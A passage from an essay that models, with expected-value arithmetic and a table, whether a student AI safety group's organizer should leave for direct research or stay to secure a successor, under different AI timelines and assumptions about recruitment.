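- Human safety research remains useful for T more years and is worthless after that.
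- A year of direct work has the same value whoever does it and whenever they do it.
- The group brings one person a year into the field who wouldn't otherwise have entered it.
- That person starts work seven months into the year, the middle of Kairos's range.
- If the organizer leaves now, each possible successor has a 50% chance of taking over, independently of the others. If none does, the group lapses for two years, slightly longer than the gap at Penn, and recruits nobody.
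- If the organizer stays, they give up one year of direct work and use the time to make sure of a successor.

If advanced AI is T years away, a two-year lapse in the group loses two recruits, who would have worked for T − 7/12 and T − 19/12 years, a total of 2T − 13/6. If each of k possible successors independently has a 1/2 chance of taking over, the group lapses with probability (1/2)^k. Leaving now therefore loses an expected (1/2)^k × (2T − 13/6) years of recruits' work, while the organizer gains one year.

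| Possible successors | Research useful for 2 years | For 5 years | For 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

When the figure is above one, the group's expected loss is larger than the organizer's gain. If human research stays useful for five years, an organizer should stay if there is one possible successor and leave if there are five. With three, the two choices are about equal. If human research stays useful for only two years, leaving is slightly better even with one possible successor.

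Josh's claim about organizers' careers would change the answer. If an organizer's year of work is worth three of a typical recruit's, leaving is better in every five-year case except the one with a single candidate. Kairos's new estimate has the opposite effect. If recruits took two years to start work, a two-year lapse would lose 5 years of work instead of 7.8 under the five-year assumption, and none under the two-year assumption.

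Uncertainty about timelines is a reason to stay. An organizer with one candidate who thinks timelines of two and ten years are equally likely faces an expected loss of 4.9 years of work, about nine tenths of it from the ten-year case. This makes Josh's point that timelines could be longer than people think a stronger reason to stay than it first appears. Even Kokotajlo's early 2025 forecast gave a 24% chance of timelines longer than a decade.

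The least certain assumption is that the group adds one person a year to the field. UBC's founders know of about seven former participants now working in the field, but can't tell how many would have entered it anyway. If the true figure is one person every three years, the losses in the table fall by two thirds, and staying is better over a five-year horizon only when there is a single candidate. Limited hiring would reduce the value of both staying and leaving, since a recruit or an organizer who takes a job may only displace another applicant.

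Staying is also worth less than the table suggests if the organizer spends the year running events without training anyone. The group faces the same risk a year later, and the organizer has given up a year of direct work to postpone it.

### Whether a lapse is a failure

Some organizers see letting a group lapse as a loss. Yixiong and Parv argue that a group will probably have more total impact after its leaders go than while they are there. If so, a leader who lets the group lapse gives up most of what their work could have achieved, even if they move on to an excellent job. The Chicago organizer adds that student groups have much more influence if advanced AI is at least five years away. A lapse therefore does the most harm if AI takes that long, a possibility that people with short timelines think about least.

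On the other view, a group is one way of bringing people into AI safety, and its organizers are among the people it brings in. The commenter who regretted founding a club would presumably accept its lapse in exchange for those years of direct work. Students at a university without a group can still enter the field through programs such as SPAR, which expected to accept well over 500 participants in its latest round. If such programs reach most of the students whom a group would have recruited, the field loses less than one recruit a year when a group lapses.

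This second view is easier to hold because its benefits are easier to see. Kairos has found about 80 participants in its programs who now have full-time jobs in the field, and an organizer who took such a job would count among them. Nobody has a similar count of the first-years who never heard of AI safety because their university's group had stopped, and the departing organizer won't meet them.

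The two views conflict only when keeping the group going would take a lot of the organizer's time. Writing down the passwords, describing each role and asking the most engaged members whether they want to lead might take a few days, which is little compared with a year of direct work, even if timelines are very short. An organizer who leaves without doing this has let the group lapse to save very little time. If they looked properly for a successor and found nobody, letting the group lapse may be acceptable. Staying on out of obligation, as the Oxford leader did, could take a year of their time without producing a successor.
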